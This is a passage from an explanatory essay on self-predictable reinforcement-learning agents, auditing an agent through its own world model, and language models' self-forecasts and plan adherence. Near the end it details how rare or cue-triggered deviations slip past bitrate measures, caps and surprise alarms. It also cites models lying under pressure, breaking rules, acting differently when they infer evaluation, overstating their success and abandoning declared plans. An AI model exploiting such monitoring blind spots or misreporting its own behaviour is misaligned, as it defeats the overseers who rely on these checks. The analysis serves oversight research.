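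People's expectations also depend on which plans come to mind. In *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations*, Nakahashi and Yamada (2018) showed 47 adults part of the path of an agent collecting pieces to build a product. Participants rated how likely each of four products was to be the agent's goal. Their average ratings correlated more closely with a model that favours plans that are easy to predict from the path so far (0.916) than with a model that weighs every possible plan (0.765).

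The model that weighs every plan did worse when the agent still had several kinds of piece to collect and so could continue in many ways. The researchers designed the tasks so that the two models would disagree, and the exhaustive model fit a few participants better. But the results suggest that most people settle on a few obvious plans. This works well if the agent follows one of them, but if it follows a regular plan that isn't obvious, people could infer the wrong goal.

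### A strange detour and a hidden schedule

Suppose a robot always delivers to a ward through the laundry, a route of 55 m, although the main corridor route is only 40 m. Its own model predicts the route perfectly. A newcomer who expects the robot to be efficient, with β at 0.2 per metre, gives the detour a probability of about 5%. Suppose the newcomer also allows a 1% chance that the robot has a fixed habit of going through the laundry, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each trip.

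Another robot passes people on the left or right according to a long pseudorandom list in its memory. Its code records its place in the list, so its model makes no errors either. The table shows how much each robot surprises a person, in bits, after they have seen it a given number of times.

| Times already seen | Laundry detour | Pseudorandom list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 1 |
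| 2 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 1 |

The detour is the more surprising behaviour at first, but by the fourth trip it is almost fully predictable. The list never becomes any easier to predict. We can see why by splitting a person's average surprise into two parts:

average surprise = H(behaviour | what the person knows) + D(actual behaviour ‖ what the person expects)

The entropy H is the surprise that remains however long the person watches, and the divergence D is the surprise that comes from wrong expectations. The detour has zero entropy, so all of its surprise comes from wrong expectations, which practice corrects. But anyone without the list faces 1 bit of entropy and zero divergence, so practice has nothing to correct.

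Self-predictable training can lower the entropy, but it does not directly lower the divergence, and a habit such as the detour raises it. A visitor who meets the robot once needs only to predict it at that first encounter, while a nurse who sees it every day may care more about how predictable it is after practice.

Training is much more likely to produce behaviour like the detour than like the list. Agents in simulation have already learned to take longer routes, but it is almost impossible for a neural network to forecast a strong pseudorandom sequence unless the designer supplies the list. A more realistic version of the problem is a robot that passes on the left whenever its battery is below half. Its model can easily track the battery, but the choice looks arbitrary to passers-by. A battery light on the robot would help them more than further training.

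### How much practice helps

People can learn the laundry detour quickly because it takes one sentence to describe, but the movements of a jointed arm are harder to learn. In *Familiarization to Robot Motion* (2014), Dragan and Srinivasa tested how well 25 people could learn to predict HERB, the two-armed robot from their work on legible motion. Participants watched it reach for a bottle in 13 places on a table. Before and after watching, they imagined how the arm would move in a given situation, watched videos of three possible movements, and chose the one they had expected.

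The robot's planner chooses each path by minimising a fixed objective function, so the robot's own software could predict the movement exactly. People picked the correct movement from three options 62% of the time before practice and 77% afterwards, compared with 33% for random guessing. The options differed by at least 20 cm at the hand or elbow, so mistakes would matter in real use.

The researchers then changed the cost function so that the arm used its wrist less and its shoulder more, which is the opposite of how people reach. This motion did not become highly predictable to people, even after they saw more than twice as many examples. An unfamiliar way of moving is therefore not always easy for people to learn to predict, even if the robot follows it exactly.

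Practice also made people more comfortable working near the robot, but many of them moved closer than was safe. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that less predictable motion might sometimes be safer because it prevents this over-trust. The first experiment lasted only about 50 minutes. Months of daily contact might teach people more, but might also make them less careful.

### Teaching people what an agent will do

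Teaching can be more effective than showing people a fixed set of examples. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) describes a study that taught people about agents in small grid worlds, then asked them to predict each agent's path in six new layouts. In one task, an agent delivering a package treats crossing mud as equivalent to taking three extra steps, so it makes a two-step detour to avoid mud but not a four-step one. Someone who has seen only the shorter detour could easily expect the longer one too.

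The researchers analysed results from 204 people and scored their predictions by regret, which is how much less reward the predicted path would earn than the agent's actual path. People who saw a fixed series of demonstrations had an average regret of 0.42. When the teaching also included tests, corrections and new demonstrations aimed at each person's mistakes, average regret fell to 0.24. Most of the improvement came in a harder task, where the agent had to decide whether a skateboard was worth fetching. Regret in that task fell from 0.62 to 0.33.

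Participants who received the better teaching did not rate their own understanding higher, which is another reason to test people's forecasts directly. Regret also misses some errors. If two routes earn the same reward, predicting the wrong one gives zero regret, even though someone standing in the robot's way needs to know which route it will take.

Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, notes that people's understanding of complicated policies seems limited, even after several kinds of teaching. In Narayan's own study, people remembered a policy better if they explained their reasoning and corrected examples of wrong behaviour. The people who best predicted the robot's behaviour inferred what it was rewarded for and then worked out what it would do.

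That strategy would be hard to use with a self-predictable agent. Lee and colleagues told participants which features affected the reward, and they could see those features on the map. An information penalty depends on a hidden model, and it changes as the model learns. Telling people that the robot avoids places it can't predict would help only if they could guess which places those are.

### Mistaking predictability for caution

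When people watch a learning agent, they often infer goals that its designers never gave it. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) interviewed nine people as they watched a simple agent learn to cross a frozen lake. One participant inferred that the agent wanted to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although its reward didn't include safety. Another described its moves as a system. The researchers suggest that observers may see more deliberate strategy in an agent than there is.

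The interviewer had asked what was going on in the agent's "brain", which may have encouraged such answers. But in a larger study of robots, with 34 people, 816 responses and more neutral questions, observers still attributed goals such as efficiency and careful handling to the robots. Their estimates of how much the robots had learned, however, followed the robots' actual progress. Both studies used ordinary agents that were still learning, so they don't show how people would interpret a trained self-predictable policy.

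The same mistake could be dangerous with a self-predictable car. Someone who saw the agents trained by Jarne Ornia and colleagues slow down on a highway might conclude that the agents value safety and expect them to slow down at a roundabout too. But at the roundabout, the same penalty made them drive faster.

### Whose model is in the objective?

In robot-motion research, Dragan and Srinivasa include a model of the observer in the robot's planning objective, whereas RPC's objective uses the agent's own model. If people's expectations changed, the best motion under the observer model would change, but RPC's objective would not.

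The two objectives favour the same behaviour when the efficient path is also the easiest for the agent's model to predict. On an empty road, both favour staying in the lane. In a crowded corridor they can conflict, because people expect the robot to take the direct route, while the information penalty may lead it to take an empty tunnel instead.

A designer can sometimes make a robot both predictable to its own model and legible to people. A robot that always swings its arm outwards to show which cup it is reaching for is easy for its own model to predict. RPC's penalty doesn't reward the swing but needn't discourage it either, so the designer could add a reward for legibility. This may be worth the effort, since Dragan and colleagues found that motion planned without regard to an observer made collaboration harder.

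An observer model is only useful if it matches real people, who may disagree about how a robot should move. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* proposes asking people which motions they would choose or endorse in a given situation, and fitting a model to their answers. Designers could then refine the model using people's corrections while the robot is moving. The model would still depend on whom the designers asked, so they would need to test it in new situations.

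### An experiment with human forecasters

None of the three main papers on self-predictable policies appears to report a test with people. Eysenbach et al. predict that their agents will be easier to model, but their experiments measure quantities such as reward, bitrate and robustness. Jarne Ornia et al. say that their agents' slower highway driving is "arguably" more predictable. You et al. leave human-machine interaction to future work.

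A direct test could use simulated driving, since people already have expectations about how cars behave. Researchers would train RPC agents at, say, 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10 bits per observation, as well as ordinary agents, with several random seeds for each. They would then select agents with similar rewards and average speeds. Otherwise, people might find the compressed agents easier to predict only because they drove more slowly or had learned the task better.

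Participants would watch short clips that stop before the car acts, and give probabilities for its next three actions and its position a few seconds later. The researchers could score these forecasts in bits. They could also record how long each forecast took and how confident participants felt, as *Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods* (2024) did with 26 participants.

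Participants would get no feedback during the first block of clips, which would measure how well they can predict the agents at first encounter. After a practice block with feedback, they would forecast the agents' behaviour in situations they hadn't seen. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019) used a similar test, in which people studied examples of an agent's decisions and then predicted its actions in other states. That study disguised the names of diseases and drugs so that prior knowledge wouldn't help. A driving study should keep the scenes recognisable, because part of the question is whether the agents fit people's existing expectations.

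Every agent should face the same set of traffic situations, and also drive freely in a separate test. Comparing the results would show whether a compressed agent is easier to predict in a given situation or just avoids the difficult ones. The experiment could also include two scripted cars, one that repeats a strange detour and one that follows a hidden schedule. If practice didn't help people predict the detour, or seemed to help them predict the schedule, something would be wrong with the experiment.

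| Result as the bitrate falls | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Forecasts improve from the first clip | The training helps newcomers as well as regular observers |
| Forecasts improve only after practice | The training helps people who see the agent often |
| Forecasts improve only when the agent drives freely | The agent is avoiding situations that are hard to predict |
| Forecasts do not improve | Lower bitrates do not make these agents easier for people to predict |

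To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in forecast accuracy from 60% to 65%, the study would need about 1,470 independent forecasts at each bitrate, or 37 people making 40 forecasts each. Forecasts by the same person, or about the same agent, tend to be right or wrong together, so the real number would be higher. Even so, an online study with simulated cars would be much cheaper than one with robots in a hospital.

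## Auditing an agent through its own model

An overseer who can't predict an agent by watching it may still be able to run its networks. With copies of the encoder, policy and world model, the overseer can compute the action the policy would take next and use the world model to forecast the result, without moving the robot.

### Rolling the robot forward

For the corridor robot, this roll-forward audit has five steps:

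1. Encode the robot's latest observation as a code z.
2. Use the policy to choose an action from z, and the model to forecast the next code from z and that action.
3. Repeat step 2 with the forecast code until the rollout covers the period of interest.
4. Translate the codes into something readable, such as positions on a floor plan.
5. Let the robot run, and compare the forecast with what happens.

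The encoder, policy and model all produce probabilities, so the overseer would repeat the rollout many times. If the robot steers left in 70 of 100 rollouts, the forecast is a 70% chance of left. If the policy picks left or right with equal probability, the forecast is 50% for each, which is accurate but doesn't help a person in the robot's path.

Encoding fails if the code leaves out something that matters, such as the patient on crutches, because no later step can put it back. The rollout has a different weakness. RPC trains its model only on single steps that start from a code the encoder produced, but from the second step of a rollout onwards, the model has to work from its own forecasts.

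How fast the errors grow depends on the situation. If they double every ten steps, an error of 1 mm becomes about 1 m after 100 steps, or ten seconds. If the policy keeps steering back to the middle of the corridor, it does so in the rollout too, and small errors shrink. Junctions are harder to forecast, because a slight error in timing can put the simulated robot ahead of a trolley when the real one has to wait behind it, and from then on the forecast no longer matches the real trip. The real robot keeps correcting itself with its sensors, so it can drive well even when its ten-second forecasts are useless.

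*Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* contains the closest test of this procedure, using Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. A separate network had to predict an agent's next five actions, and a single mistake counted as failure. For MuZero, an agent that plans by searching through simulated moves, the network succeeded 40% of the time when it had only the current state and action, and 87% when it also had MuZero's plan. For two agents without explicit plans, the researchers trained a world model alongside each one and ran the agent's policy in it for five steps. When the world models were accurate, these rollouts led to better predictions than the plans did.

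The researchers then made the world models worse by shrinking the network, replacing a quarter of the agent's moves with no move, or displaying the agent up to one square from its true position. Predictions based on rollouts generally lost more accuracy than those based on plans. In one example, the shrunken model predicted that a box would be pushed through a wall. Five steps would be only half a second for the corridor robot, so the experiment gives little idea of how a ten-second audit would perform.

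### Translating the codes

RPC learns its codes without reconstructing observations, so it has no decoder to turn a code back into a scene. The overseer would have to train one on logs that pair each code with the recorded positions of the robot and the people nearby.

A decoder can easily hide gaps in the code. Suppose the patient is in the corridor on one trip in 20, but the code doesn't record whether the patient is there. A decoder that shows the most likely scene will always show an empty corridor and be right 95% of the time. A decoder that gives probabilities will instead report a 5% chance that the patient is there on every trip, and that constant figure is a useful warning sign that the code lacks the information.

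The decoder also learns from the encoder's codes, but the audit uses it on forecasts, which may combine features in ways the encoder never does. More training can also change what the codes mean. As the shrinking example showed, a reversible change to both the codes and the forecasts doesn't affect the bitrate, but it could make an old decoder wrong.

The overseer can test the model and the decoder separately. To test the model, the overseer compares its forecast codes with the codes the encoder later produces. To test the decoder, the overseer decodes the encoder's codes and compares the result with recorded positions.

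An overseer can read the actions in a rollout without a decoder, using simple geometry to compute the robot's predicted path from the wheel speeds and steering angles. The path doesn't show who will be standing along it.

### The two open-loop guarantees

A robot that acted on such a rollout in the real world would be under open-loop control, and Eysenbach and colleagues prove two guarantees about how much return it would earn. One sets a floor:

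return without observations ≥ γ/(1 − γ) × exp(J/γ)

J = E[Σ γᵗ((1 − γ) log r + log m − log φ)]

Here J is the average over trips on which the robot observes normally. It is high when rewards are high and the model forecasts the codes well. The theorem requires every reward to be positive, so it doesn't apply to the corridor robot, which receives −10 for a collision. J uses the logarithm of the reward, whereas the published training algorithm uses the reward itself. An overseer could calculate the floor for any agent with positive rewards, but RPC as tested doesn't directly maximise it.

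The other guarantee, the loss bound from the tests with missing observations, is that acting without them lowers the expected return by at most R_max √(C/2). The proof compares the probabilities of whole trips with and without observations. The surroundings and the policy are the same in both cases, so those terms cancel, and the divergence between the two distributions equals the information cost C. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, the probability of any event can therefore differ by at most √(C/2). If returns lie between zero and R_max, multiplying by R_max gives the bound. If returns can be negative, we have to multiply by the gap between the highest and lowest return instead.

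In this formula, C is the information budget per episode, measured in nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms. The bound guarantees nothing once C reaches 2 nats, or about 2.9 bits.

RPC had a budget of 0.3 bits per observation in some experiments. If γ is 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps, and an agent that uses its full budget on average would use 30 bits, or about 21 nats, over that horizon. The bound then allows a loss of 3.2 times the highest possible return, so it guarantees nothing. Eysenbach and colleagues don't give the base of their logarithms, and if the budget is in nats, the total is 30 nats. Even with γ at 0.9 and a horizon of ten steps, a budget in bits would total 3 bits, or 2.1 nats, and the bound would still guarantee nothing.

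The table applies both guarantees, with γ = 0.99, to a robot that earns the maximum reward of 1 at every step when it can observe. It shows how much of that return each guarantees the robot will still earn without observations.

| Bits per observation | Nats per episode | Guaranteed by the floor | Guaranteed by the loss bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.07 | 93% | 81% |
| 0.01 | 0.69 | 50% | 41% |
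| 0.1 | 6.9 | 0.09% | Nothing |
| 0.3 | 21 | Less than a billionth | Nothing |

The floor is higher in this example and never quite reaches zero, but it is no more useful at realistic budgets. It also drops quickly if some rewards are close to zero, because their logarithms are large negative numbers.

### Return is weaker evidence than a forecast

Even with a strong guarantee about return, an overseer would know little about how accurate the forecasts are. Suppose the robot drives down an empty corridor without its sensors and delivers its parcel. It earns the full return, but the forecast could have placed it two metres from its true position the whole way. Many different trips earn the same return, and an overseer wants to know which one the robot will take.

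The codes might not describe positions. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest thinking of a code as a compact representation of a sequence of actions. A code that means "straight on for ten seconds" could work well without observations yet contain no information about the corridor. So the fact that RPC keeps earning reward when observations are missing is only indirect evidence that an audit would work. Forecasting the robot's position to within 20 cm at every second is much harder to do by luck.

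The proof of the loss bound does imply a more useful result, which the paper doesn't mention. The audit's rollout generates codes and actions exactly as the robot would without observations, so the information cost over the audited period limits how far the rollout's probabilities can be from the true ones, for any event that depends only on the robot's codes and actions. At 0.3 bits per observation, they can be off by at most 32 percentage points after one new observation and 72 after five, and the limit is useless from the tenth on. At 0.1 bits, it lasts for 28 observations, or almost three seconds.

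So a low bitrate helps someone who can run both the policy and the model, at least over short periods. The actual errors may be much smaller than these limits. But the limits are averages, and they are looser where the robot uses more bits, such as close to people.

### The agent's model or the overseer's

Joint training should make the agent's model good at forecasting this policy, because the model and the policy adapt to each other. The model's forecasts are also in the form the policy uses, so the audit never has to generate a camera image. A separate model of the same size would probably be worse at forecasting the next second of a routine trip, although nobody seems to have compared the two.

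But the same training can hide the model's mistakes. Eysenbach and colleagues warn in *Mismatched No More* that an agent may act in ways that don't expose an inaccurate model's errors. A self-predictable policy is rewarded for acting this way, so its model's excellent record may be weak evidence of what will happen when the usual corridor is closed.

The model also inherits any distortion in the codes. If the codes leave out the patient, the audit will show a clear run whether or not the patient is there, and comparing forecast codes with actual codes won't reveal the problem.

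An overseer could instead train a separate model on recorded states, as Jarne Ornia and colleagues do, and include people's positions. The world models in the Sokoban experiments worked roughly like this. The researchers painted one empty square blue, which had no effect on the game, and trained the world models to predict the whole picture. For the two agents without explicit plans, rollouts in the world models helped predict whether they would step on the blue square, but access to their internal states did not. The extra training did not make the agents play worse.

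A separate model also lets the overseer test situations that haven't happened yet. The overseer could add a patient who doesn't step aside, run the robot's encoder and policy, and see whether the robot brakes. The agent's own model can't run this test if its codes can't represent the patient.

To test the policy on simulated scenes, the overseer's model has to produce whatever the policy's encoder takes as input. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* warns that this may be impractical for camera images of real roads. An easier option is to train a network to forecast the robot's path directly from recorded states, but then the overseer can't see how the policy responds to an unfamiliar scene.

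It is probably best to use both the agent's model and the overseer's. The agent's is better suited to predicting the robot's next few actions, and the overseer's to predicting how those actions affect people. Someone should find out why if the two disagree, but even when they agree, both could be wrong about a closed corridor because they learned from the same routine trips.

### Asking a language model what it will do

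Agents built on language models can forecast their own behaviour in words, which an overseer can read without a decoder. But a verbal forecast is itself an output of the system under audit, and ordinary training does little to make it match what the system later does. In RPC, a wrong forecast directly reduces the agent's reward, but the forecast is latent and therefore hard to read.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured how strong that connection is. They tested 12 models on nine sets of tasks, covering behaviour such as lying under pressure, breaking rules while using tools, and giving up a correct answer when a user objects. For each kind of situation, they measured how often a model showed the behaviour and compared that with the rate it had predicted. A correlation of 1 would mean the predictions tracked the differences between situations perfectly.

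| Basis of the forecast | Correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's own prediction, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's own prediction, given its record in other situations | 0.19 |
| Another model's prediction, given the same record | 0.28 |
| The model's own prediction, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its prediction for "capable AI agents in general", given the same questions | 0.28 |
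| Other models' predictions about themselves, given the same questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

A model's predictions about itself were no better than its predictions about AI agents in general, and they made its behaviour look less harmful. The larger models in the study, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, were not detectably better at predicting themselves than the smaller ones. On tasks with many steps, the models saw only the opening situation, so some of those failures may be due to the difficulty of predicting many steps ahead.

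These comparisons matter for an audit because asking the agent is only worthwhile if its answers add to what an outside model could predict. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) sets the same standard for introspection, that a model should describe its own state better than another model with the same information. On average, the models that Blandfort and Pawar tested did not meet this standard.

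### Can training improve self-forecasts?

Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models, each on records of its own behaviour. All four became much better at predicting how readily they would agree with statements. For Llama-3.3-70B, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.93. But the training also changed how the models behaved. Afterwards, Qwen2.5-72B's predictions fitted its old behaviour (0.95) better than its new behaviour (0.85). The paper gives Llama as its main example of this problem, although its table shows Llama's predictions fitting the new behaviour better.

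RPC avoids this lag by updating the policy and model together throughout training. A language model trained once on its past behaviour may need to be measured and trained again.

The improvements were also narrow. In another experiment, the models learned to predict features of their next response, such as its second word. Llama's accuracy rose from 46% to 74%, but its predictions of its general tendencies hardly improved. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) notes that a model could predict these features by simulating its response and then describing it. That would be like a roll-forward audit of a single step, and could be useful to an overseer whether or not it counts as introspection.

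Researchers also disagree about what earlier successes show. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), one group found that models trained to predict their own behavior did better than other models trained to predict that same behavior. Another group replied that models are better at predicting models similar to themselves, and that each model is most similar to itself.

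Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) report more encouraging results in *Self-Interpretability*. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices using random hidden weights, such as how much ceiling height matters when buying a flat. The correlation between the weights the models reported and the weights they used was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. After training on accurate reports about some kinds of choice, the correlations for other kinds rose to 0.74 and 0.75. Reports also became more accurate for choices whose weights the researchers had not instilled. These reports describe how a model decides, but an overseer could use them to forecast which option it will pick.

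Training can also improve forecasts of an action's results. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model trained to predict how its environment responds. On a set of computer-terminal tasks, the share of its stated predictions that came true rose from 69.9% to 78.3%. Like RPC's model, it forecasts the result of an action already chosen, so an overseer doesn't learn from it which action is coming.

Agents' forecasts of their own success are often far too optimistic. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked ten models to estimate their chance of success after every tool call in a set of programming tasks. Only one became substantially less overconfident as it worked, and all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), a Gemini agent that had finished its tasks put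 its chance of success at 77%, but it had succeeded on only 22% of them.

### Declared plans

Agents often write a plan before they act, which gives an overseer a forecast without the overseer having to ask for one. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, tested how well such plans predict what agents do. Three models planned tasks in four test environments and then acted one step at a time. They could see the plan, but nothing forced them to follow it. A program checked whether they carried out every step in order, allowing extra actions in between. The models passed this check on between 12% and 68% of their plans, depending on the model and the environment. The table shows the results for Qwen3.6-35B by length of plan.

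| Environment | Under 4 steps | 4–5 | 6–7 | 8–10 | Over 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated household (ALFWorld) | 67% | 37% | 10% | 1% | 0% |
| Web tasks (Mind2Web) | 62% | 32% | 18% | 9% | 4% |
| Programming (SWE-bench) | 48% | 22% | 14% | 6% | 4% |
| Web tasks (WebArena) | 66% | 59% | 40% | 18% | 5% |

Some of this decline comes from plan length alone. An agent that follows each step with a probability of 80% will complete a three-step plan in order 51% of the time and a 12-step plan 7% of the time. Departing from a plan can also be sensible when something unexpected happens. Even so, an overseer who approved a plan of more than ten steps would rarely see this model carry it out as written.

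In *From Plan to Action*, Hirzel and Jabbarvand (2026) studied 21,120 runs by programming agents, most of them with plans supplied by the researchers, and found that periodically reminding agents of their plan could reduce violations of it.

A stricter approach is to make the software around the agent enforce the plan. When Oota and colleagues built programs that did this, success rose from 48% to 92% in the simulated household and from 36% to 44% on programming tasks. The method that did best in the household carries out several plans and keeps the best result. Some of that gain therefore probably comes from extra attempts, which a robot in a real corridor wouldn't get. But the programming result suggests that holding an agent to its plan needn't make it less capable. If the agent also had to ask before changing the plan, the overseer would learn of each change before it happened.

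## Rare deviations and average measures

An overseer who can't approve every plan in advance may rely on measurements of how predictable the robot has been. Bitrate, entropy rate and file size each reduce a long stretch of behaviour to one number. A rare deviation is a departure from usual behaviour that happens too seldom to noticeably change an average.

### How little a deviation adds

Suppose the corridor robot deviates at random with probability ε at each step. The choice adds this much entropy per step:

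H(ε) = ε log₂(1/ε) + (1 − ε) log₂(1/(1 − ε))

The table compares this with RPC's budget of 0.3 bits per observation.

| Frequency of deviations | Surprise when one happens | Average added per step | Share of a 0.3-bit budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 steps | 10 bits | 0.011 bits | 4% |
| 1 in 10,000 steps | 13 bits | 0.0015 bits | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 steps | 20 bits | 0.00002 bits | 0.007% |

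A driving policy that takes ten steps a second and deviates on one step in a million will deviate about once every 28 hours. One such deviation could injure someone, but no overseer would notice the resulting change of 0.00002 bits in the average.

The true entropy rate rises by these amounts if each deviation changes where the robot goes. RPC's information cost and the surrogate entropy rate don't rise, because both take the robot's action as given.

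Another problem with file size is that the recording may not contain the deviation. In the 30 episodes that You and colleagues recorded for each agent, a deviation that happens once in a million steps would have a 3% chance of appearing if each episode lasts 1,000 steps. If it does appear, the file needs about 15 extra bits to store when it happened, plus a description of what the robot did.

### Deviations that follow a cue

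A robot might instead deviate whenever it sees a particular cue, such as a red trolley. RPC then penalizes only the information the robot uses to detect the cue. If red trolleys appear at random on one step in 10,000, recording them takes at most 0.0015 bits per step. The penalty is the same whether the robot responds by slowing down or by turning into the kitchen, unless the response leads to situations that are harder to predict.

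The robot may need no extra information to read the cue. Its code might already record trolleys because the robot has to steer around them. The cue could also be a time of day that the model can forecast, or a combination of things the code already tracks, such as a low battery on the third floor. A fixed response to the cue needn't raise the entropy rate either.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) note in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that language models sometimes infer from cues that they are being evaluated and behave differently as a result.

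### When a rare act pays

Suppose the model gives a probability of one in a million to the code that triggers some unusual act. Choosing that code incurs a one-time penalty of log₂(1,000,000), or about 20 bits. If each bit lowers the objective by λ, the act is worthwhile whenever it raises the return by more than 20λ. With λ at 0.05, that threshold is 1 point, a tenth of the reward for a 10-point delivery.

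RPC's best encoder, which tilts the model's forecast towards codes with higher returns, switches quite sharply. It chooses the unusual code 3% of the time when the gain is 15λ, 51% when it is 20λ and 97% when it is 25λ. Rarity offers little protection, because the penalty grows only with the logarithm of how rare the act is. If the model assigns an act a thousand times less probability, the penalty rises by only 10 bits.

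The bit budget doesn't correct this, because RPC raises λ when the average number of bits per step exceeds the budget, and 20 bits in a million steps hardly changes that average. An agent would also use its bits on high-stakes exceptions, as the HalfCheetah agent trained by Eysenbach and colleagues took more bits from more valuable observations.

The designer wants many of those exceptions, such as an emergency stop. If stopping for a child avoids a loss of 10 points and uses 20 bits, the robot gains by stopping as long as λ is below 0.5. If a tight budget pushed λ above 0.5, the robot would lose by stopping. Raising λ is therefore a poor way to prevent harmful deviations. It removes the exceptions with the smallest gains first, and leaves those where the robot gains a lot by doing something the designer forgot to penalise.

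However, training may provide too few examples for the robot to learn such an exception. A one-in-a-million situation would arise about three times on average in the 3 million steps of RPC's main experiment, and there is a 5% chance that it wouldn't arise at all. A deviation that rare is more likely to come from how the networks respond to unfamiliar situations than from the reward. A situation that arises once in 10,000 steps would occur about 300 times, giving the incentive much more chance to take effect.

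### Measures that look at the tail

An overseer could limit the largest surprise on any single step instead of the average. With a cap of 10 bits, the robot could not choose a code that its model gave a probability below about one in 1,000. But the robot can meet this cap without changing its behaviour, by making its model's forecasts vaguer. If the model always reserves a probability of 0.1% for the unusual code, the surprise stays within the cap, and this adds only 0.0014 bits of surprise to every ordinary step.

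Checking a cap also takes a lot of data. To be 95% confident that the robot exceeds it on fewer than one step in a million, the overseer has to observe 3 million steps without a violation. The cap can reduce performance too. If the model hasn't reserved enough probability for some emergency, the robot can't respond to it without exceeding the cap.

A less extreme measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), which averages over the worst outcomes only. Deng, Khan and Zou (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, define it for rewards as follows, when the distribution is continuous:

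CVaR_τ(Z) = E[Z | Z ≤ VaR_τ(Z)]

Here τ is the share of worst outcomes to average over, and VaR_τ is the cutoff for that share. The same idea works for surprise, where the highest values are the worst. Suppose one step in a million has a surprise of 20 bits and the rest have none. The average is 0.00002 bits over all steps, 0.002 over the worst 1% and 0.2 over the worst 0.01%. It reaches 20 bits only when τ is one in a million or smaller, so the overseer has to know roughly how rare the deviation is before choosing τ.

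Learning takes more data when τ is small. Deng and colleagues study agents that apply CVaR to future rewards at every step, and show that the data needed to learn a good policy grows no faster than 1/τ². *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) gives a lower bound that also grows as 1/τ². Looking at the worst 1% instead of the worst 10% can therefore take about 100 times as much data. An agent that considers only the worst possible outcome needs data in proportion to 1/p_min, where p_min is the smallest non-zero probability of any transition. If p_min is one in a million, the agent needs on the order of a million samples for every state-action pair. These results assume a simulator that can start from any state.

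Designers can apply CVaR at each step or once to the total reward. Deng and colleagues point out that applying it only to the total may let an agent enter catastrophic states as long as the risk to the total stays acceptable. Applying it at each step is more cautious, but as they define it, this version takes an ordinary average over the agent's own random choice of action. Like the surrogate entropy rate, it would include a robot's one-in-a-million random act in the average and not in the tail.

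Optimizing CVaR also lowers average performance. *ACReL* (2021) describes policies that avoid catastrophic trajectories but have a lower expected return. For example, suppose the corridor robot earns 10 for driving past people, except on one trip in 1,000, when it hits someone and gets −10. A service tunnel always earns 9. The corridor averages 9.98, but a tenth of its worst 1% of trips are collisions, so its CVaR at 1% is 8, and the robot takes the tunnel. This is sensible if the aim is to avoid collisions, but it lowers the average reward by about 10% and keeps the robot away from the people it serves.

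A third option is a hard limit on the bits used in each episode. RPC's budget is an average over episodes, so one episode can go far over if others stay under. Suppose a typical trip uses 30 bits and the limit is 45. A 20-bit deviation would then put a typical trip over the limit, but a robot that had used only 20 bits so far could still make the deviation without going over. A robot at the end of a busy trip might have too few bits left for an emergency stop. To check that fewer than one trip in 1,000 goes over, the overseer needs about 3,000 trips without a violation.

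### Alarms on the agent's own surprise

Another approach is to raise an alarm whenever the agent's model predicts a new observation poorly. The overseer only has to keep the model running after training and compare its forecasts with the encoder's codes.

Real deviations are rare, so even an accurate alarm would be wrong most of the times it went off. Suppose the alarm catches every deviation and goes off by mistake on 0.1% of ordinary steps. In a million steps there will be about one deviation and 1,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. At ten steps a second, a false alarm would go off every 100 seconds on average, and people would soon stop checking them. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to one in a million.

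Requiring several surprising steps in a row before raising an alarm would help if false alarms were independent and deviations lasted a while. But false alarms probably come in clusters, because a trolley that is hard to predict at one step may stay hard to predict for several seconds. Frequent alarms are easier to tolerate if they make the robot slow down or save a recording for later, instead of calling a person.

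The alarm can also miss deviations completely. If the robot randomly turns into the kitchen, the model receives the turn as an input and correctly predicts the kitchen. If a red trolley triggers the turn, the trolley's arrival may cause a prediction error, but no larger than if the robot ignored the trolley. If the trigger is a time of day that the model tracks, the deviation causes no prediction error at any point. Training encourages such deviations over unpredictable ones, because it penalizes the agent less when the model predicts the deviation.

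Conversely, the alarm goes off when a child runs into the corridor, even if the robot does what it should. It responds to surprising events in the world, but the overseer wants to know about surprising choices by the robot. An outside predictor that doesn't receive the robot's next action is better suited to detecting those choices, although its alarms would have the same base-rate problem. A roll-forward audit could reveal a cued deviation in advance, but only if the simulated trip included the cue.

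### Estimating how often rare behaviour happens

Most recent work on estimating the probability of rare behaviour concerns language models, because so many people use them. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent in deployment.

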